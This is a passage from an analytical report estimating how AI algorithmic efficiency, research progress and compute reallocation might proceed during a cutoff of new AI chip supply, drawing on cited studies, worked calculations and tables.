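*The Price of Progress* (2025) makes this kind of correction and finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with about threefold due to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75, but warns that it rests on a small group of open models over a short time. Open models are still a good choice for this purpose because many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition keeps margins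 low.

The hardware correction may be too small. It assumes that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year, a rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines in operations per dollar. Inference hardware has improved faster. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using 4-bit arithmetic did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100 when running Qwen3.5. The chips came out about three years apart, so the improvement was about 2.3-fold a year. Using 2.3 instead of 1.3 would reduce the gain from better algorithms to 1.8-fold. That is probably too low, since few of the models in the price data can have run on B300s, but the comparison is a good reason to include low values in the estimate.

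### Counting newer chips as better software

The main mistake in estimating efficiency is to count hardware improvements as algorithmic ones. Li's figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth in the capacity to run agents is easy to misread in this way. It is well above the growth in computing power, and the difference might look like the result of better software. The growth breaks down as follows:

**4.6 = 2.6 (more computing power) × 1.8 (more agent capacity per unit of computing power)**

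The factor of 1.8 comes largely from newer chips, which have more memory and faster connections for each unit of arithmetic. A cutoff would stop both kinds of growth, apart from what the few chips that still arrived would add. *Is a compute crunch coming?* similarly estimates that more and better chips increase the capacity to serve a model of fixed size 3.4-fold a year. The estimate excludes improvements in the models by design.

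The main calculation should therefore include better memory only once, in the count of chips. Any extra weight newer chips get in that count should stay fixed throughout the cutoff, so that efficiency gains include only those from software and better models.

Nvidia advertises up to 15 times as much output per megawatt from the GB300 rack as from H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. These figures compare different generations of chips. They are useful for deciding which chips should run which models, but an owner of H200s could not expect anything like an 80-fold gain from new software.

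### One cluster over two years

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s answers one million requests an hour at a fixed level of quality. No new chips arrive, and 4% fail each year, so 9,216 still work after two years. The table uses yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold, threefold and sixfold, which are close to the bottom, middle and top of the range for GPQA Diamond.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
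| Efficiency gain per year | 1.5× | 3× | 6× |
| Efficiency gain over two years | 2.25× | 9× | 36× |
| Requests per hour after two years | 2.1 million | 8.3 million | 33 million |
| Chips needed for the original million | 4,444 | 1,111 | 278 |

In the low case, the cluster handles 0.9216 × 2.25 = 2.1 million requests an hour, so it could maintain its original service with fewer than half of its chips, even with slow progress and no replacements. Using the 13-fold yearly price decline as the efficiency gain would give 156 million requests an hour, nearly five times the high case, because the price decline also reflects hardware the cluster doesn't have and changes in profit margins unrelated to the chips.

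The results apply only while the quality and the type of request stay the same. If users moved to longer tasks that took ten times as much chip time, the cluster would handle about 210,000 requests an hour in the low case and 830,000 in the middle case, both fewer than on the first day.

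## Judging whether progress would continue without more compute

Every measured efficiency gain comes from years when computing power was growing fast. Researchers tested new methods on more chips each year, then used those methods in larger training runs. Nobody has measured how fast efficiency improves when the number of chips stays the same, so this part of the estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

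Right after chip deliveries stopped, researchers could run as many experiments as before, and they would keep finding improvements. People disagree about whether a constant number of experiments would keep multiplying efficiency by the same factor each year. Optimists point out that many important advances took little computing power, and that AI now helps researchers make more discoveries. Pessimists reply that ideas get harder to find, and that some of the biggest past efficiency gains grew only because training runs got larger.

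### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett cataloged 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 at full speed could do in about 11 hours.

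Barnett then asked which of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on computing power. Limiting them to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting the total number of operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop because they produce the same result faster, although testing such a method can still require many chips at once.

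A cutoff would leave companies with far more than eight H100s. If the trends in Barnett's data continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, about 0.002% of the 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents sold by December 2026. A shortage of chips for a single discovery would therefore not limit progress.

These figures leave out much of the compute used in research. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing each innovation, so failed ideas and most later tests at larger scale are missing. The catalog also omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything developers do after the first stage of training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

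Barnett's data also give a reason to expect a slowdown. The number of operations used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, not counting innovations that took almost none. If that continued, a company with a fixed amount of computing power could run only 40% as many such projects after one year and 16% after two. But researchers probably used more computing power partly because they had it. Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less computing power.

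### Getting more out of each experiment

Choosing better experiments could make up for being unable to run more of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and allowed up to 40 hours on one H100 per attempt. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the programs. The coding agent was the same in every attempt. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions.

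Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a result that took an expert 40 hours of GPU time would take the model about 17. During a cutoff, a 2.3-fold gain would replace about ten months of growth in experimental compute at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. To replace all the missing growth, efficiency would have to rise 2.6-fold every year. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, which is much faster than 2.6-fold a year.

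It would be risky to rely on that trend for two years of a cutoff. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, and found that performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The problems were also unusual in that a model could check its score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

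The models also invented nothing fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions and about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts, and it found none with a component absent from the existing literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The human experts did not invent anything new either, so this is weak evidence on whether people would do better. TasteVal is therefore evidence about steady improvement, not about breakthroughs like the Transformer.

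### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

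METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

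The finding is good evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, but much weaker evidence about a cutoff, because training compute kept growing. A company that improves its models twice as fast while adding chips at the usual rate might still slow down if it could no longer add any. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

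Research also uses chips for more than training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. If he is right, much of the speed-up would have been impossible with a fixed stock of chips, unless Anthropic had moved chips to research from other work.

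### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that past efficiency gains depended on growing compute. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from 2012 to 2023. Most reduced the computation needed by less than half. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

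Much of the difference comes from the size of the training runs. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a design often used before the Transformer, needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The Transformer already existed in 2017, so much of this later "progress" came from using it in larger runs.

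A better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text also saved more in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this rule and the Transformer together. They conclude that limits on computing power, including those caused by chip supply problems, might substantially slow how quickly methods improve.

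The study's estimates for 2023 are long extrapolations, because its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The study also ends before the recent advances in reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale differently.

A cutoff would stop training runs from growing, but companies could still make them as large as before, so applying small-scale results directly would be too pessimistic. By these estimates, the Transformer would still have provided about a 77-fold gain if training runs had stopped growing in 2017. A comparable discovery during a cutoff would deliver its full value at today's scale, although researchers might have trouble recognizing it if it looked unremarkable in small tests.

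Researchers might also have looked for different methods if chips had been scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they developed methods suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have. This seems plausible, but finding such methods would take time, and they might not save as much computing power.

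### Forecasts with slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate the size of the slowdown. They measure progress by *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew at a steady rate.

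Their model assumes that researchers need computing power to find better methods and that new ideas get harder to find. In the long run this gives:

**growth in efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute**

Here *λ* measures how much additional experiments speed up discovery, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency growth eventually falls to zero.

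Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows more slowly after about 2028. In their forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A cutoff of supply from Taiwan would slow the growth of computing power much more sharply than these projections do.

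Efficiency would still not stop improving on the first day. Keeping experimental compute constant in their equations and setting *λ* to 1, so that twice as many experiments speed up discovery twofold, gives:

**efficiency after t years = (1 + c × t)^(a ÷ c)**

In this formula, *a* is the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain before the cutoff, and *c* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth in experimental compute. If efficiency had been rising sixfold a year and experimental compute 2.6-fold, then *a* is 1.79 and *c* is 0.96. Efficiency would rise about 3.5-fold in the first year and 7.4-fold over two years, compared with 36-fold at the old pace. Losing growth in experimental compute matters less if additional experiments partly duplicate each other. With *λ* at 0.5, efficiency would rise 4.3-fold in the first year and about 12-fold over two years.

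This model's most important assumption is that better methods depend only on experimental compute, and the data do not test it. Whitfill and colleagues checked a different relationship, how time horizon rises with training compute, in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found roughly what they expected. It is hard to separate the effect of experimental compute from the effect of more researchers in the historical trend, because both were growing over the same years.

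Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out the possibility of AI researchers speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the model unless Anthropic's experimental compute also began growing faster, as Tadepalli suggests. An earlier paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on computing power would slow progress somewhat, but that more work on better methods would make up part of the loss.

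### Replacing experiments with thinking

How much AI researchers could help in a cutoff depends on how well research work can replace computing power. A researcher with more time can plan experiments carefully, predict some results without running them, and learn more from small tests. But at some point the researcher has to try the idea on real hardware. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. If computing power and labor matter equally at the start, a standard formula is:

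**research input = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Suppose a company begins with one unit of each. A cutoff keeps its computing power at one unit, while AI helps its researchers do 10 or 100 times as much work:

| How well labor replaces compute | Research input with 10 times the labor | Research input with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
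| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Well (σ = 2.58) | 4.6 | 35 |

If labor is a poor replacement for computing power, research input can at most double, however many AI researchers the company adds, because they would produce ideas faster than the chips could test them. If labor is a good replacement, fixed computing power hardly limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If the companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that would suggest they could easily replace employees with computing power.

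The estimate of how well labor can replace computing power depended entirely on how computing power was measured. Using the total amount available for research gave 2.58, which means labor is a good replacement. The second measure was the number of experiments close to the size of the latest models that a company could run, because bigger models need bigger tests. It gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and implies that labor cannot replace such experiments at all.

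The data are too limited to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used one-third as much computing power as training. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024.

Taken literally, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic second result implies that AI researchers could not speed progress up much. It does not show that a cutoff would keep progress from continuing at its earlier pace. The result depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and that number would not fall if research compute and training runs stopped growing together. By assuming a constant ratio between the two, Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number had not grown in the past either, and methods improved anyway.

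Many forecasters choose a value of *σ* near the middle. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labor and experimental compute are about equally important and uses a formula in which *σ* is 1. To double the overall pace of progress, AI would then have to speed up researchers' work about four- to nine-fold at first, and perhaps ten-fold by now, because easy ideas run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

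Tadepalli uses a formula of the same type, with a weight of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on computing power. With those weights, if a cutoff stopped experimental compute from growing 2.6-fold a year, effective labor would have to grow by an additional factor of 2.6^(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or about 2.2, every year to compensate. A company that had just gained a tenfold speed-up from AI could cover that for a while, but would then need further gains.

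### AI researchers also need chips

AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, but the table above assumes the extra labor uses no chips. Whitfill and Wu model the number of AI researchers as the effective compute available for inference divided by the amount each one needs. During a cutoff, a company could add AI researchers only by making inference more efficient or by taking chips from other uses.

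Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power for research and human staff who provide 100 units of labor. With *σ* at 1, its research input is √(100 × 100) = 100. It then moves 40 units of computing power from experiments to AI researchers, and each unit supplies 10 units of labor. Labor rises to 500 and experimental compute falls to 60, so research input rises to √(500 × 60), or about 173. If the AI labor had needed no chips, experiments would have kept all 100 units of computing power and research input would have been about 224.

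Better inference software would improve this result without any new hardware. If each chip could run twice as many AI researchers, the same 40 units would provide 800 units of labor, and research input would rise to √(900 × 60), or about 232. Progress might sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips if AI researchers keep finding methods that let each chip run more of them. Whether this cycle speeds up or dies out depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how well labor can substitute for experiments.

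TasteVal's time limit on the H100 did not count the computing power needed to run the AI models. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100. The rest was for AI, including the coding agent that the human experts also used. Experiments in frontier research are much larger, so AI labor would probably be a smaller share of the total cost.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model would need fewer experiments if it thought longer. They made Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, and it often used the time to predict outcomes and decide in advance when to stop an experiment. It used experimental compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the range for this estimate includes no improvement. Total costs rose by about half, but the approach would be attractive if experiments were scarcer than inference.

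### Chinese labs under export controls

The closest thing to a real test is in China. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and their models have kept improving.

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to do arithmetic as fast as an H100 but with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers used 8-bit arithmetic and wrote their own communication software to make up for the slow connections. According to the company's technical report, training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. This fits Barnett's view that a shortage leads researchers toward methods that save computing power.

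DeepSeek's GPU-hours cover only the final version of the model, not the earlier research and experiments, for which computing power might be a bottleneck. DeepSeek also relied heavily on discoveries made elsewhere. It had developed only five of the 17 innovations in V3 that Barnett cataloged, and he thinks that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three of them, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, and did not count any as a frontier model when it came out. The hardware gap is larger, since the United States has nearly eight times as much AI computing power as China, equal to about two years of growth at the recent rate. Chinese companies have therefore stayed closer in capability than one would expect from their country's share of chips.

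That somewhat supports the optimistic side, but China has not experienced anything like a cutoff. The computing power available to its companies kept growing. Nvidia legally sold them H800s until late 2023 and weaker chips for much of the time since. Chinese companies also used smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad.

Even Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, depended partly on stockpiled parts made in other countries. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) for Huawei's AI chips. Intermediaries had placed the orders without revealing who the chips were for. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before new US restrictions took effect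 at the end of 2024. Huawei could therefore keep making AI chips for some time without equivalent factories in China, so its output in those years is better evidence of how stockpiles can delay the effects of a cutoff than of how a company would cope without them.

Chinese developers also learned from companies with more chips by reading American research, studying American products and, in some cases, training their models on the outputs of American ones. This takes much less compute than running many failed experiments to find out which approaches work. In a worldwide cutoff, the leading companies would have nobody ahead of them to learn from. China's experience is therefore better evidence that a company with fewer chips can follow the leaders than that the leaders themselves could keep up their pace.

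### Efficiency rates for a cutoff

None of this evidence justifies assuming that efficiency would stop improving, or that it would certainly keep its former pace. The table gives three sets of values to use in the main calculation, measured from the first day of the cutoff:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency after one year | 1.5× | 3.5× | 6× |
| Training efficiency after two years | 2.3× | 7.4× | 36× |
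| Inference efficiency after one year | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3× |
| Inference efficiency after two years | 1.6× | 3.4× | 9× |

The high values continue the central estimates of sixfold a year for training and threefold for inference, on the assumption that AI labor makes up for all the missing growth in experimental compute. The middle values start from the same two rates but use the formula for constant experimental compute. They are a compromise, because the formula leaves out AI labor, which would raise them, and the loss of gains that depend on larger runs, which would lower them.

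The low values for training are based on the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues, where a 100-fold gain over 11 years works out to about 1.5-fold a year. The low values for inference come from applying the same formula to the bottom of the measured range, which is also 1.5-fold a year. None of the values are strict limits. Efficiency could rise faster than in the high case if AI research kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Readers can also put a different starting rate into the formula.

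The choice of case matters much less for existing services than for new capabilities. Even in the low case, inference efficiency rises 30% in the first year, which more than offsets the loss of 9% of the chips. For training, effective compute had been growing nearly 16-fold a year, with growth of about 2.6-fold in computing power multiplied by a 6-fold gain from better methods. In the first year of a cutoff, better methods alone would multiply effective compute by 1.5 to 6.

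## Moving existing chips to the most important work

The remaining factor is the share of hardware that owners give to each task, which they can change without new chips. One frontier training run uses so little of the world's stock that owners could keep such runs going through almost any cutoff if they wanted to. Reallocation is much less useful as a replacement for growth, because a lab can take over other people's chips only once.

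### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

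| Lab | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The middle estimates of the five labs' use add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips start work three months after their sale, about 16 million were in operation at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the labs used about 38% of them. If the lag was six months, only 12 million were in operation and the labs used about half.

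Much of the rest serves the owners' other businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. At Meta, roughly half may go to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Smaller labs, image and video generators, and research in biology and robotics use AI chips too.

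The leading labs have been using a growing share of the operating stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of it at the end of 2025. If both quadrupled their computing power in 2026 while the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would reach 28% by the end of the year. A later cutoff would therefore leave a smaller share for them to take over.

### How a lab divides its computing power

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research (including training). Anthropic leaned more toward research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

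Final training runs, which produce the released models, take only a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

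If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its computing power. A lab in this position could triple the size of its final runs by cutting its other research by 22%. But running fewer experiments would slow future gains in efficiency.

AI agents that do research are a newer use of the same computing. They accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, a pace that can't last long on a fixed stock of chips.

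Not all of a lab's chips are available to move. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish how they divide their computing power, using the example of an invented lab with 7% of its chips idle. They count spares, machines under repair and racks not yet in use as idle, but a lab needs some of each.

### One frontier run against the whole stock

The time a training run takes is:

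**days = operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilization × 86,400)**

An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, they would need about 15 days.

A stock of 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents is about 500 times as large as that cluster. Even if owners set aside 1% of the stock for such runs, they could complete about 60 a year. Renting the 100,000 chips for 29 days would cost roughly $120 million at $1.70 per chip per hour. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

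A run of this size is realistic for a leading model, since Kaplan says most 2026 Claude models took fewer operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Other labs' runs may also be larger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

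Existing chips could also handle much larger training runs. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, enough to do 10²⁸ operations in nine months under the same assumptions. Epoch AI considers nine months about the longest run that makes economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better hardware. During a cutoff, developers would get little new hardware by waiting, so somewhat longer runs could be worthwhile.

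The final training run is only part of the computing needed to develop a new model. If that run uses a tenth of the research computing, developing a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes about 80,000 H100s for a year, which is still less than 0.2% of the stock. A chip shortage alone would therefore not stop developers from training models of today's size, even if attrition were high. They would be more likely to stop because they had decided to use the chips for something else.

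### Tripling a share works only once

Labs are used to growing quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its spending, quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025, because chips have come to provide more computing per dollar.

Suppose a cutoff fixes the world's stock, and a lab that normally grows fourfold a year manages to triple its share. The gain, measured in months of its normal growth, is:

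**months gained = 12 × ln(new share ÷ old share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

Tripling its share of chips would gain this lab 12 × ln(3) ÷ ln(4), or about 9.5 months. After that, it would again have a fixed number of chips and no growth. To gain another 9.5 months, it would have to triple its share again, and it would soon run out of chips to take. OpenAI had about 11% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, so tripling its share would have given it a third. Taking every AI chip in the world would have gained it only 19 months.

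The same formula applies when a lab moves chips between its own departments. If OpenAI stopped serving users, it could double its research computing, which is equivalent to six months of growth. Anthropic would gain only three or four months, because it already uses most of its computing power for research. Either company would also lose most of the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Matching chips to tasks

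Owners can get more from their chips, without taking any from other users, by giving each chip the work it does best. In the Artificial Analysis test described earlier, a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack ran 57.5 coding agents and an H200 ran 1.4, though the GB300 GPU does only about 2.5 times as many operations per second.

Suppose an owner has 100 H200s and 100 GB300s, and trains on the GB300s while running agents on the H200s. The GB300s provide as much training computation as 250 H200s, and the H200s run 140 agents. If the owner instead trains on all the H200s and 60 of the GB300s, the amount of training computation stays the same and the remaining 40 GB300s run 2,300 agents. Real gains would be much smaller, because few owners divide their chips as badly as in the first arrangement and the gap between the chips varies by model.

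Mixing chip types within one training run is harder. The chips usually work in step and exchange results after each round, so if every chip gets equal work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. A GB300 paired with H200s in this way would be idle about 60% of the time. Engineers can give faster chips more work, but it is simpler to keep each type in its own run and use the leftover chips for experiments or inference.

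Software is another obstacle. Developers write and tune programs for Nvidia's GPUs with its CUDA tools, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own tools. Getting a model to run efficiently on another family can take months of engineering. Anthropic already uses all three families, and Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of its capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia at that time. If chips became scarce, Anthropic could therefore immediately use a wider range of them than OpenAI could.

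### Contracts and customers

Cloud companies often rent out chips for years at a time, and Epoch AI cites a source that describes five-year contracts as typical. Very few of these contracts would expire soon after a cutoff began. If every chip had gone into a five-year contract when new, and the stock of computing power had grown 2.5-fold a year, less than 3% of it would come up for renewal in the first year. Most chips could move to other users before their contracts ended only if the customer agreed to sublet them or give them up.

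Labs also lack control over some of the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to these models through their cloud services, and a lab may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic change by around 10 to 25% depending on whether they include this capacity.

Most contracts support services that people would lose if the chips were moved. OpenAI has about a billion users, and companies have built AI into their customer support, programming and accounting. If a lab cut off its customers for six months to train a better model, they might switch to a competitor.

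### Training across distant data centers

During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and these exchanges are much slower between cities than within a building. Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters, and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Sending an update over a connection of one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after each one, they spend most of their time waiting. If they exchange updates only after every 100 steps, they spend less than 2% of their time waiting.

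Google DeepMind researchers described a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine their changes. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. INTELLECT-1 is good evidence that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but weaker evidence that a frontier model trained this way would match one trained at a single site.

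Large companies have gone further with fast private networks. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, across several data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber so they can work on the same job. Epoch AI puts the two sites' combined capacity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by June 2026. Such links take time to build and need network equipment that a cutoff would make scarce, so companies would find it hard to add many after supply stopped.

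Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is running the model on practice tasks, which each site can do on its own, sending back results and occasionally receiving a new version of the model. Scattered clusters could take over much of this work and leave the largest sites free for the stages that need fast connections.

Training runs of today's size fit easily inside one large data center. Training across distant sites would matter more if the owners of the biggest sites wanted to keep them for inference, or if a lab tried to assemble a much larger run from chips that others could spare.

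### Competition from users

Demand for inference was already growing faster than supply in 2026. Epoch AI's analysts, studying a possible compute crunch, estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending on the length of the requests. Demand at current prices might be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing roughly 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold.

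A cutoff would remove most of that growth in capacity. Under the middle estimate for inference efficiency, the same chips could do 2.2 times as much work after a year. If demand still rose 10-fold, inference would need about 4.5 times as many chips. A lab that had started with half its chips on inference would need more than twice its entire fleet for inference alone.

Demand would not rise that much, because higher prices would lead people to use less. The 10-fold figure also comes from counting tokens, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make large models more expensive and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits at busy times and encouraged customers to work at quieter times.

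Training can also reduce the number of chips needed for inference. OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. If it used a total of 80,000 chip-years of research to develop a model that did the same work in half the chip time, the new model would free 435,000 chips. Within about 10 weeks, it would save as much chip time as the research used. A lab that stopped all research to serve more users would give up such savings, so stopping makes sense only if the cutoff is very short.

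### Higher prices and mergers

The simplest way to get more chips is to pay more for them, and even a competitor may agree to rent out a very large number. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which has a competing lab, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. They are probably Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $39,000 a year per H100-equivalent, compared with about $15,000 to rent an H100. Some of the difference probably reflects the newer chips' larger memory and the value of having so many in one place.

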